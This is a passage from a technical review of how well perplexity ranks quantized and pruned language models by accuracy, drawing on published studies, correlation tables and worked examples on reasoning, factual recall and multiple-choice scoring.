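Perplexity ranks the four compressed copies of the 70B model in the correct order of accuracy. For the 8B model, the only error is that GPTQ ranks ahead of AWQ, and rho is +0.80. For Qwen3-32B, rho is −0.20, and the copy with the highest perplexity is the most accurate, 7.6 points above the copy with the lowest perplexity.

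Across the three models, perplexity orders 14 of the 18 pairs correctly. That includes 10 of the 12 pairs that compare a quantized copy with a pruned one, where the difference in damage is often large and people already expect quantization to do less damage. When both copies are quantized or both are pruned, perplexity orders only 4 of 6 pairs correctly. There are too few pairs to give a reliable rate for either kind of comparison.

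The Qwen3-32B results also look suspicious. The SparseGPT copy has nearly the same perplexity as the AWQ copy but solves less than 1 percent of the problems, while the Wanda copy does as well as the original. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, SparseGPT and Wanda scored within a point of each other. The original 32B model scored only 71.72 percent, compared with 84.53 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The test may have failed to extract answers or cut off long solutions, in which case the scores don't measure reasoning ability alone. Perplexity would not reveal either problem, but the results are not a clean example of reasoning collapsing while perplexity stays low.

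*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that protects weights according to their estimated causal effect on reasoning. With half the weights removed from a Mistral model, this method did better than Wanda on every reasoning task tested, although its perplexity was slightly higher (10.5 against 9.8). On Llama-3, its perplexity was much higher than Wanda's (428.2 against 55.6). Wanda kept more accuracy on GSM8K, consistent with its lower perplexity, but the causal method still did better on the ARC-Challenge science questions.

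## When does perplexity still put compressed models in the right order?

Perplexity has ranked quantized models more reliably than other compressed models. Among quantized copies of one model, the copy with lower perplexity is usually more accurate, and exceptions are far rarer than in the depth-pruning experiments. But perplexity doesn't reliably show how much accuracy a copy has lost, and a small rise in perplexity can accompany a large loss of knowledge.

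### The early correlations

To support their case for perplexity, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer compared perplexity on web text with average accuracy on four benchmarks (LAMBADA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA) across more than 35,000 experiments. The Pearson correlation was −0.94, meaning that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy.

Those experiments pooled models from five families, with 19 million to 176 billion parameters and precisions from 3 to 16 bits. Some of the large 3-bit models scored close to chance. A model with 19 million parameters has worse perplexity and accuracy than one with 176 billion, however carefully someone quantizes it. Such differences raise the correlation between the two measures, but they don't help anyone choose between two copies of the same model.

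The correlation of 0.94 is high partly because the models are spread so widely, which is the reverse of range restriction. With the same scatter around the same line, models spread a tenth as widely would have an expected correlation of about 0.27. The actual correlation among copies of one model could well be higher than that, because some of the scatter comes from differences between model families.

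Jin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models*, ran a similar check on Qwen chat models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They quantized each model to 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and with SpQR, a method that keeps the most sensitive weights at 16 bits. Then they correlated the perplexities of the 12 quantized models with 18 scores from ten benchmarks.

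The average absolute correlation was 0.79. It was 0.91 for GSM8K, 0.89 for MMLU (a broad exam) and 0.58 for SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. For one measure of the quality of news summaries, it was only 0.22.

Averaging the absolute values of correlations counts a benchmark as agreeing with perplexity even when lower perplexity goes with worse scores. On BBQ, a social bias test where zero is the best score, copies with lower perplexity were *more* biased on questions that left the answer open. The average included that correlation of 0.765 in the same way as the others.

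The 0.91 for GSM8K is also less impressive than it looks, because a 72-billion-parameter model usually solves more arithmetic problems than a 7-billion one, with or without quantization. Comparing copies of the same size is fairer. Jin and colleagues' accuracies here are averages over five benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and SNLI:

| Copy | 7B: perplexity | Accuracy (%) | 72B: perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
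|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpQR, 4-bit | 11.97 | 56.41 | 8.64 | 71.76 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 12.31 | 54.86 | 8.77 | 71.38 |
| SpQR, 3-bit | 13.40 | 55.45 | 8.84 | 70.67 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 15.10 | 51.42 | 10.19 | 66.89 |

Perplexity orders 11 of these 12 same-size pairs correctly, and the accuracies in the other pair differ by only 0.6 points. So its success here doesn't depend on differences in model size, although the 3-bit GPTQ copies are easy to rank because they are so much worse than the rest.

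### Settings of one model

Sathyanarayanan and Xu made the same kind of comparison with more candidates. They worked with four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and quantized the activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. In most tests they left the weights at 16 bits. All the activations at one token share a scale, and the step between neighboring 4-bit values is

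$$\text{step} = \frac{\alpha \times \text{largest activation}}{7}$$

The clipping ratio α is at most 1. A smaller α gives a finer step but cuts off the largest activations. Most of the settings also rotate the activations before rounding and reverse the rotation afterwards. The first rotation spreads a few very large values over many coordinates.

In these settings, perplexity ordered 33 of 34 pairs correctly. Accuracy was measured on closed-book question answering, in which a model has to answer from memory, with 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. In the published scores, the only pair in the wrong order is two settings of Qwen3-4B with nearly equal perplexities, 10.71 and 10.82.

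In all four models, the setting with the lowest perplexity also lost the least accuracy on average over the two sets of questions, so choosing by perplexity would have given zero selection regret.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu included some deliberately poor settings, which make ranking easier. But six of the 34 pairs have perplexities within 5 percent of each other, and perplexity puts five of those six in the right order. Some of the accuracy differences in these pairs are small enough to be due to chance.

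Perplexity also ordered 27 of 29 pairs correctly on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and 21 of 23 on questions about long documents. In the published scores for a slightly different set of settings, perplexity orders 32 of 36 pairs correctly by average accuracy on commonsense tasks (the two ARC sets, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and LAMBADA).

These tasks mostly test recall and the ability to find information in a text. None requires a long chain of thought, so the result provides little evidence about multi-step reasoning. In von Rad and colleagues' comparison of quantized and pruned models, ranking models by perplexity led to more errors on that kind of reasoning.

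Another recent comparison of quantization methods, in *PLoQ* (Tahmasebi, Pellauer and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar result. It tests the paper's own method and three older ones (ResQ, QuaRot and QuIK) on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All four methods reduce both weights and activations to about 4 bits. In the results from the paper's own tests, WikiText-2 perplexity correctly orders all 33 same-model pairs by average commonsense accuracy and 32 of the 33 by MMLU accuracy. The exception is two copies of the smallest model that both score about 28 percent on MMLU, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

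Some of those comparisons are also easy. QuIK and QuaRot ruined Qwen2.5-7B, raising its perplexity from 6.85 to more than 3,000, so any measure would have ranked them below the other two.

### Perplexity against a more specific test

A test aimed at one ability can rank quantized models less accurately than perplexity does. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also gave their models lists of random token pairs and asked for the partner of one token. Scores on this retrieval test matched the order of closed-book accuracy in only 27 of the 34 model pairs.

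The test with random tokens also missed a real improvement. The usual software could rotate one of Qwen3-4B's inputs only in separate blocks, which left large values behind. Rotating the whole input at once lowered the tuned model's perplexity from 10.29 to 8.67 and, averaged over three random rotations, cut the TriviaQA loss from 11.2 to 6.0 points. The test showed no clear gain until Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the random tokens with common English words in an ordinary format.

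Perplexity was also a good way to choose α. On three of the four models, the value with the lowest perplexity matched the best value's score on the retrieval test, within the margin of error. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored 1.5 points below the best value, while leaving α at 1 scored 2.5 points below.

Even here, accuracy on some tasks can fall when perplexity improves. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu trained a rotation of Qwen3-4B's other inputs to minimize loss on text, perplexity fell from 10.29 to 9.73 and TriviaQA accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but accuracy on the retrieval test fell by 6.2 points.

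### Order and size

Even when perplexity ranks compressed models correctly, it does not measure how much accuracy they lost. For each model, Sathyanarayanan and Xu chose the α with the lowest perplexity, as an engineer would. The next table shows how much perplexity rose and how much closed-book accuracy fell, both as percentages of the original values. For Qwen3-4B, it uses the version with the full rotation.

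| Model | Rise in perplexity | Drop in TriviaQA accuracy | Drop in NQ-Open accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 17% | 22% |

Sathyanarayanan and Xu's conclusion that perplexity understates the damage depends on comparing percentage changes in two quantities with different units. There is no reason to expect a 7 percent rise in perplexity to correspond to a 7 percent drop in accuracy. Llama's 7 percent rise in perplexity is an increase in loss of just 0.07 nats per token.

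The stronger evidence is that similar changes in perplexity can accompany very different losses of accuracy. Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized the weights of two tuned models to 4 bits as well. Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity rose by 0.38, and its accuracy loss on TriviaQA grew from 5.9 to 13.3 points. With the block rotation, Qwen3-4B's perplexity rose by 0.29, but its accuracy loss grew only from 12.4 to 13.3 points.

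Adding weight-quantized copies to the comparison also makes the ranking slightly worse. Perplexity then orders 55 of 58 same-model pairs correctly. Both new errors involve the Llama copy with quantized weights, which lost more accuracy than two copies with slightly higher perplexities.

The results of Tahmasebi and colleagues show the same mismatch. Compared with ResQ, their method lowered perplexity by 5.6 percent on Llama-3.2-1B and raised commonsense accuracy by 0.3 points and MMLU accuracy by 5.6 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered perplexity by only 0.5 percent but raised commonsense accuracy by 1.4 points and MMLU accuracy by 1.3 points. They used only part of each benchmark, so differences of about a point may be noise, but the 5.6-point MMLU gain is too large to be noise.

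A correct ranking is enough for an engineer choosing among compressed copies of a model that take up the same memory. To decide whether the best copy is good enough, or whether a smaller file is worth the loss of accuracy, the engineer needs to know how much accuracy the copy has lost on the task.

### Which answers disappear

Most of the accuracy that Sathyanarayanan and Xu's models lost was on factual questions that few models answer correctly. On a set of 2,000 closed-book questions, each model under its best 4-bit setting missed 139 to 164 that it had previously answered correctly, and correctly answered only 44 to 58 that it had previously missed. If rounding had only made the answers more random, these two numbers would have been closer.

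They then counted how many of the other three original models could answer each question. The quantized models lost 43 to 51 percent of the questions that none of the others could answer. Of the questions that all three others could answer, three models lost 6 to 9 percent and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19 percent.

The probability that the original models gave to these answers doesn't fully explain why compression removed them. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared right answers with similar original probabilities and found that the models still lost those that no other model got right far more often. The odds of losing an answer fell by about half for each additional model that got it right.

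This would explain why perplexity rises so little. Common words and patterns make up most of an ordinary text, and a forgotten fact affects only the few tokens that depend on it. Scores drop much less when the prompt contains the fact. On CoQA, which supplies the passage, they fell by at most 6 percent under the tuned settings.

Here, a fact is "rare" if few of the four models know it, regardless of how often it appears in training text. Measuring rarity by popularity on Wikipedia may give a different result. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters lost more of their accuracy on popular entities than on rare ones under eleven compression methods.

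### Noise and deleted signal

Perplexity orders quantized copies most reliably when the rounding errors act like random noise. A standard approximation for the rise in loss shows why:

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_j F_j\,\varepsilon_j^2$$

Here ε is the rounding error in coordinate *j*, and *F* measures how sensitive the loss is to that coordinate. The errors are squared, so their signs don't matter. If this approximation held, random noise of the same size in each coordinate would do as much damage as the real errors.

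Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this by replacing the real errors with Gaussian noise of the same average power in each coordinate. In a second control, they kept the size of each error but chose its sign at random. They first applied both controls to activations rounded to 3 bits, without rotation, at a single point in a model. The task was to copy the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token.

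The real errors left 0.1 percent of the original accuracy, the Gaussian noise left 68 percent, and the errors with random signs left 70 percent. So most of the damage came from the pattern of the errors, not their size.

The pattern arises because rounding turns small values into zero. Suppose four activations are 14, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.7, and α is 1. The largest value determines the step, which at 4 bits is 14/7 = 2, so every value smaller than 1 in size rounds to zero. The result is 14, 0, 0, 0.

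Rotation prevents this. The standard 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix, which combines the values by adding and subtracting them, turns the four activations into 7.4, 5.8, 7.5 and 7.3. The step is now about 1.07. After rounding and reversing the rotation, the values are 13.9, 1.07, −1.07 and 1.07. These are approximate, but the small values remain nonzero and have the right signs.

The real models followed the same pattern. Without rotation, 93 to 98 percent of the values at the most affected inputs rounded to zero at 4 bits. These values carried 19 to 31 percent of the signal's energy (the sum of its squares). With full rotation, 19 to 22 percent of the values rounded to zero, and they carried only 0.5 percent of the energy. After rotation, Gaussian noise did about as much damage as the real errors on the copying task, but clearly less on the retrieval test in two of the models.

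Perplexity can rank compressed copies in the wrong order when some are damaged mainly by noise and others mainly by deleted values. A 6-bit copy of Gemma-2-2B without rotation had a better perplexity (11.42) than a rotated 4-bit copy with a badly chosen α (13.33). But on 50 questions about passages placed in a long text, the unrotated copy scored 29.5 percent and the rotated one 51.0 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference is 9 to 35 points.

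On Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity put two compressed copies in the right order, but a small difference in perplexity came with a large difference in accuracy. A rotated copy with a perplexity of 14.19 lost 11.7 points on TriviaQA, while an unrotated copy with a perplexity of 14.98 lost 23.0. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found no comparable gap on Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen3-4B, and could not explain why it appeared in only two of the four models.

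Unequal losses at the same perplexity can come from how the size of the errors varies across coordinates, as well as from deleted values. On Llama-3.2-3B with full rotation, the real errors gave a perplexity of 8.84 and Gaussian noise gave 8.94. Of the 777 closed-book questions that the original model answered correctly, the model with the real errors lost 227 and the model with the noise lost 506. Giving the real errors random signs raised the loss only to 242, so the signs did not matter here. The difference came from the variation in error size, which the Gaussian noise did not reproduce. On Qwen3-1.7B, the gap was much smaller, with 247 questions lost to the noise and 211 to the real errors.

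### Two-bit models

The case for order without size is clearest at very low precision. *Saying, Not Knowing* (October 2026) tests whether compressed models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters can still define 429 rare English words, such as "dirge". Its most heavily compressed copies use about 2.6 bits per weight. The rank correlation of 0.96 between the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions comes from nine of these copies. Here are eight of them, with both changes relative to the same model at higher precision:

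| 2-bit copy | Rise in perplexity | Definitions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-7B | 18.0% | none |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.7% | 43.6% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 137.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 145.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 241,000% | 100.0% |

Perplexity puts the compressed models in nearly perfect order, but no cutoff works well. Rejecting every copy whose perplexity rose by more than 40 percent would exclude Qwen2.5-7B, which kept almost all its definitions, and keep Qwen2.5-0.5B, which lost a fifth of them. Perplexity rose almost equally in Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B, but Granite lost twelve times as large a share of its definitions.

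A model's absolute perplexity doesn't provide a cutoff either. A 3-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity of 15.38 and could define 47 percent of the words. The uncompressed Qwen2.5-0.5B had almost the same perplexity, 15.29, and could define 68 percent. Both use the same tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable.

The 0.96 correlation, like the earlier ones, comes from pooling models of different sizes, and compression tends to hurt small models more on both measures. That makes it weaker evidence about choosing among copies of one model than the 33 pairs out of 34. Perplexity still rose sharply when a model failed completely. The 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which produced only digits and fragments of text, had a perplexity of 21,797, against 9.04 for the original.

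Complete failure may be a different process from ordinary damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites work by Zhou and colleagues that distinguishes errors that build up as noise from a collapse in which parts of the model stop working. After a collapse, restoring activations from the original model did not bring back the right answer.

### Knowledge loss at almost the same perplexity

In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) made one of the best-known arguments against perplexity. They combined existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, summarization and other abilities into a benchmark called LLM-KICK and ran it on compressed versions of Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. They counted a compressed model as matching the original if it scored at most 5 percent lower.

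With the best pruning methods, perplexity hardly changed until about half the weights were gone. On FreebaseQA's factual questions, no pruning method matched the original model after removing 30 to 35 percent of the weights. Quantization did better, but even at 8 bits, factual accuracy fell by about 8 to 10 percent.

Averages over several benchmarks can miss damage like this. Jin and colleagues quantized the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 8 bits with GPTQ, the method Jaiswal and colleagues used, and found no loss in average accuracy over five benchmarks (57.21 percent, against 57.10 for the original). The models and tests differ, so the two results don't conflict.

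LLM-KICK is strong evidence that a small rise in perplexity does not guarantee a small loss of knowledge. It is weaker evidence that perplexity ranks compressed models in the wrong order, because Jaiswal and colleagues mainly compare compressed models with their originals and report no rank correlations. A rise in perplexity that looks negligible on a graph can still be measurable, and would then rank the pruned model below the original.

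The loss also depended on whether the model had to recall the answer or could find it in the prompt. When Jaiswal and colleagues put relevant documents in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna matched the unpruned model with about 40 percent of its weights removed, and the 13-billion-parameter version did so with about 50 percent removed.

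## Why can a model with lower perplexity reason worse?

Perplexity is an average over every token of a finished text. When a model solves a problem, it has to write the text itself, and some tokens matter far more than others. Multiple-choice accuracy depends on how the right option compares with the wrong ones, which perplexity doesn't measure. Compression can therefore change perplexity and reasoning accuracy by very different amounts. Some of these reasons follow from simple arithmetic. Others are supported by experiments, but few of those experiments measured both perplexity and reasoning in the same compressed models.

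### Averaging

Imagine a worked solution of 1,000 tokens. Of these, 990 are ordinary words with a loss of 2.0 nats each (the nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). The other ten are decisive tokens, such as the digits of intermediate results. The model is fairly sure of them, so they cost only 0.1 each. Here are two invented compressed copies:

| Copy | Loss per ordinary token | Loss per decisive token | Perplexity | Chance of sampling all ten decisive tokens correctly |
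|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 0.1 | 7.25 | 0.37 |
| A | 2.05 | 0.1 | 7.62 | 0.37 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.5 | 7.35 | 3 in 10 million |

Copy B has the lower perplexity but almost never solves the problem. Its worse predictions of the decisive tokens add 14 nats to a total loss of almost 2,000, while copy A's slightly worse predictions of ordinary words add 49.5. Copy B's perplexity would stay below copy A's until its loss on each decisive token reached 5.05 nats, which means giving that token a probability of 0.6 percent.

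The last column assumes that the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, copy B might still succeed, because a loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 22 percent, which could be the highest of any token.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) used the task of copying a string of zeros and ones to prove that averaging can hide an error almost completely. Their proof uses an earlier result that a wide class of transformers makes nearly the same predictions for two long inputs that differ in a small enough share of their positions. Suppose a model confidently copies a very long string of zeros. If one digit is changed to a 1, the model still writes only zeros, so the copy is wrong, but the loss is high only at that position. If the loss is 7 nats there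 and 0.001 at each of the other 999 positions, the average is 0.008 and the perplexity is 1.008, close to the perfect score of 1.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model. As the strings got longer, the model's losses on the two strings converged, while its probability of copying the changed digit fell sharply. The proof and the experiment both compare two inputs to one model. They show that a wrong answer can have very low perplexity, but not how often this gives the worse of two compressed models the lower perplexity.

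Real chains of thought are about as uneven as the invented one. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of each token, which is the model's expected loss when the token is drawn from its own probabilities. About 51 percent of tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 percent were above 0.672. The low-entropy tokens therefore contribute at most about 0.005 nats to the average loss, while the high-entropy tokens contribute at least 0.134. A compressed model could become several times less reliable on the low-entropy tokens with little effect on perplexity.

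### Which tokens are decisive?

In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that errors on confident tokens do the most harm. They quantized the weights, activations and key-value cache of reasoning models to 4 bits. Then they ran the original and 4-bit models side by side and took each new token from one or the other, depending on how certain the original was. Using the original for the confident tokens, mostly digits and operators, recovered much of the lost accuracy, while using it for the uncertain tokens, mostly connecting phrases, recovered little.

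That comparison may be unfair, because confident tokens are far more common and the original model may have written more of the solution. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by adding random noise to the model's predictions at either the most certain quarter of the tokens or the least certain quarter. Noise on the certain tokens lowered accuracy far more on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. However, the noise was proportional to the scores it disturbed, so confident predictions may have received more of it.

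The 4-bit model's first choice at confident tokens almost never changed, but the chance of sampling some other token rose. If the probability of the right token falls from 99.9 to 99 percent, the loss on that token rises by only 0.009. Over 500 such tokens, however, the chance of never sampling a wrong one falls from 61 to 0.7 percent. Real accuracy would fall less than that because some wrong tokens do no harm.

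*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* points to tokens where the model is uncertain. In its comparison, quantization changed the model's predictions most at words like "wait", which open a new line of thought, and least at mathematical content. For example, a 3-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the correct reasoning early on a competition problem, then kept reconsidering and never stopped.

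The two findings are compatible. A small change at a digit can do more harm than a large change at a connecting word, and a wrong sum is a different failure from an endless solution. One study also quantized its models to 4 bits throughout, while the other used 3 bits. But the differences between the findings mean nobody can yet list the decisive tokens in advance. Scoring only the final answer doesn't solve the problem either, because the model can copy that answer from its reasoning, as Mishra's pruning experiments showed.

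Averaging can hide decisive errors, and there is good evidence that quantized models make such errors. This may explain the wrong rankings in published comparisons, but that is still a conjecture because neither study checked whether the worse model had the lower perplexity.

### The gap between options

A model gets a multiple-choice question right when it gives the right answer a higher probability than the others, however low that probability is. Suppose a model gives the right answer a log-probability of −10 and the wrong one −12. One kind of compression changes these to −13 and −15. The right answer is now 20 times less probable, but it still leads by 2, so the model gets the question right. Another kind changes the original values to −11.5 and −11. The loss on the right answer rises only half as much, but the model now picks the wrong answer.

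Even at a single token, perplexity can stay the same while the model's output changes. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.40, the loss is 0.92 however the other 0.60 is divided. Greedy decoding picks the right token if 60 other tokens have 0.01 each, but a wrong one if another token has 0.50.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much the wrong options matter. They used uncompressed models from five families and asked how closely the score on each question followed the amount of computation used in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they scored the same answers in several ways:

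1. With the log-probability of the right answer as the score, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 with computation.
2. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed options cut that share to about 40 percent.
3. Counting answers only as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

The second step brings in the wrong options, and it caused much of the weakening in the link between loss and accuracy. As models get larger, the probability of the right answer rises steadily, but the probabilities of particular wrong answers fluctuate. The same steps turn a compressed model's losses into its accuracy, so compression should cause a similar problem. Its size would depend on how much each compression method changes the probabilities of the wrong options. This experiment did not test that.

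### Confidence

Perplexity also rewards a model for being suitably unsure. Veličković and colleagues analyze a simple case in which a model answers yes-or-no questions and is always equally confident. With accuracy *a* and confidence *c*, the average loss is

$$L = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 70 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61 nats. A model that is right 75 percent of the time with a confidence of 0.95 has a loss of 0.79 nats, because each wrong answer has a loss of 3.0 nats. The less accurate model therefore has the lower perplexity. At a confidence of 0.95, the second model would need an accuracy of 81 percent to match the first model's loss.

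Veličković and colleagues then looked for this effect in a small transformer trained to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 training steps and compared the copies. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, loss and accuracy were closely related, with a correlation of 0.94. On strings of 128 digits the relation reversed, and copies with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy on the long strings had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident.

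These were stages of training, not compressed models, and the task was artificial. But compression also changes confidence. Lee and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization lowered the probability of the model's first choice and raised the probabilities of the alternatives. In an overconfident model, that could lower perplexity without improving its answers. This might explain a result from von Rad and colleagues, in which a 4-bit copy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B had slightly lower perplexity than the original but solved 4 percentage points fewer GSM8K problems. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and a difference that small could have other causes.

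### Differences between benchmarks

If these effects vary from task to task, perplexity should track some benchmarks better than others. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* found large differences under low-rank compression, which replaces weight matrices with products of thinner ones. It covers four compression methods and ten models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The paper prints its Pearson correlations between WikiText-2 perplexity and accuracy as positive numbers and treats high values as agreement:

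| Benchmark | Options | What the model scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | Whole sequence | 0.77 |
| PIQA | 2 | Whole sequence | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | Whole sequence | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | Whole sequence | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | Whole sequence | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | 2 | Single token | 0.20 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. The smallest group for any one method has 48 compressed models. Even with only 48 models, and treating them as independent, the 95 percent intervals would not overlap: they would be about 0.62 to 0.87 for HellaSwag and −0.09 to 0.46 for BoolQ.

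The paper proposes three causes. The first is the scoring method. A HellaSwag score sums the losses over a whole sentence, much as perplexity does, while a BoolQ score depends on one "yes" or "no" token. The second is adversarial filtering. WinoGrande's creators removed questions that a program could answer from word statistics, so skill at predicting ordinary text helps less. The third is the content of the task. The right ending to a HellaSwag scene is usually the most natural text, but in a question about facts or logic, the right and wrong answers can read equally well.

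All three explanations are plausible, but six benchmarks are too few to distinguish them. BoolQ is the only one with single-token scoring, but its content also differs from the others. WinoGrande is the only one the paper lists as filtered, but HellaSwag's creators also chose its wrong endings to fool the language models of the time, and HellaSwag has the highest correlation of the six. The scoring argument is also incomplete, since a model that predicts text better may give higher probabilities to the wrong sentences as well as the right ones.

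Another possible cause is that some of the compressed models give almost the same answer to every BoolQ question, as some of Kim and colleagues' pruned models seemed to do. We have no reason to expect perplexity to predict which answer a model repeats. Scores on two-option benchmarks also have less room to vary above chance. Scoring the same BoolQ questions as single words and as full sentences would show how much the scoring method matters.

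Every number in the table also pools models of different sizes and families, so the correlations among compressed copies of a single model could be quite different.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

The benchmarks in that table all give the model a list of possible answers. A pruned model can often still choose the right answer from a list when it no longer produces that answer on its own.

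Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested this by asking the same questions both ways. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and gave it short passages with questions in several languages. They kept only the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. The table shows the share for which the pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer wrote it:

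| Language | Chosen but no longer produced |
|---|---|
| English | 12% |
| Russian | 34% |
| Arabic | 35% |
| Swahili | 39% |
| Bengali | 50% |

In these cases, the first token of the right answer usually ranked near the top, with a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 possible tokens, but greedy decoding always takes the top-ranked token. Over all the questions in a smaller test, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9 to 37.8 percent, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten random samples hardly changed (57.0 percent before pruning and 56.3 after). This shows that pruning had not erased most of these answers, although sampling ten times is not a practical way to answer questions because the user would not know which answer to believe.

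Some of the failures may be due to wording. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one answered "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues' program checks the output for the expected words, so it marked the second answer wrong, although it is only less precise. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may have helped by showing the expected style of answer.

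The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, but not in the smaller Qwen3 models. Their ability to choose the answer declined at least as much as their ability to write it, which looks more like lost knowledge.

With whole parts of the model removed, the difference can be extreme. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight of one kind or the other from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Scores are in percent:

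| Version | Multiple choice, five benchmarks | GSM8K | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Without 8 attention parts | 69.8 | 36.2 | 20.9 |
| Without 8 feed-forward parts | 64.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

NQ-Open asks for short factual answers, so even a task with little writing can collapse while multiple choice falls by 5 points.

He and colleagues trace the difference to the last step of the calculation. A model first gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and then a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Small changes in logits can make large changes in probabilities. Suppose two tokens have logits of 10 and 9, and pruning changes them to 9.4 and 9.6. The two pairs of logits point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.998). But the first token's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.45, so it is no longer the first choice, and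 the similarity of the probabilities is only 0.86. He and colleagues derive an approximation for the size of the shift:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p}(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the left measures how far the pruned model's probabilities *q* have moved from the original *p*. On the right, Δ*z* is the change in each logit, *T* is the sampling temperature, and the variance gives more weight to tokens that were more probable before pruning. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same.

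Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this disturbance. The letters A to D were usually not among the model's most probable next tokens, and pruning shifted the probabilities of such unlikely tokens much less. The letters often stayed in the same order of probability.

This explains how multiple-choice accuracy can miss damage, but it does not explain well how perplexity could miss it. At a temperature of 1, the divergence in the formula is also the average rise in loss on text that the original model wrote. If softmax amplifies the damage at ordinary tokens, perplexity on that text should rise too. Neither He and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues compare their results with perplexity. Their experiments are strong evidence that multiple-choice accuracy overstates how well a pruned model can generate text, but only indirect evidence about perplexity.

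### Accumulating errors

Small errors are more likely to spoil a long solution. If each of 50 steps succeeds with a probability of 0.99, and one mistake ruins the answer, the model succeeds 61 percent of the time. At 0.97 per step, it succeeds 22 percent of the time, although the loss per step has risen by only 0.02 nats. Real steps are not independent, and a model sometimes corrects a mistake, so the calculation only illustrates how fast accuracy can fall.

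Perplexity also doesn't measure how well a model continues from its own mistakes, because the model predicts each token from the correct earlier text, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. A model writing a solution has to continue from what it has already written, including any mistakes. He et al. compared the outputs of an original and a pruned Qwen2.5-7B as each wrote its own answer. The outputs were most similar at the first token, when both models had read only the same prompt, and diverged sharply afterwards.

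Nguyen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a pruned model can predict supplied text well but do badly when it writes its own. They removed 60 percent of the weights from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, then fed it the original model's correct solutions. At the point where the original ended its reasoning, the pruned model gave the stop marker a probability of 96 percent on AIME 2025 problems and 92 percent on MATH-500 problems. Yet when it wrote its own solutions, it often failed to stop. On MATH-500, 41 percent of its unfinished solutions already contained the right answer, typically about 13 percent of the way through.

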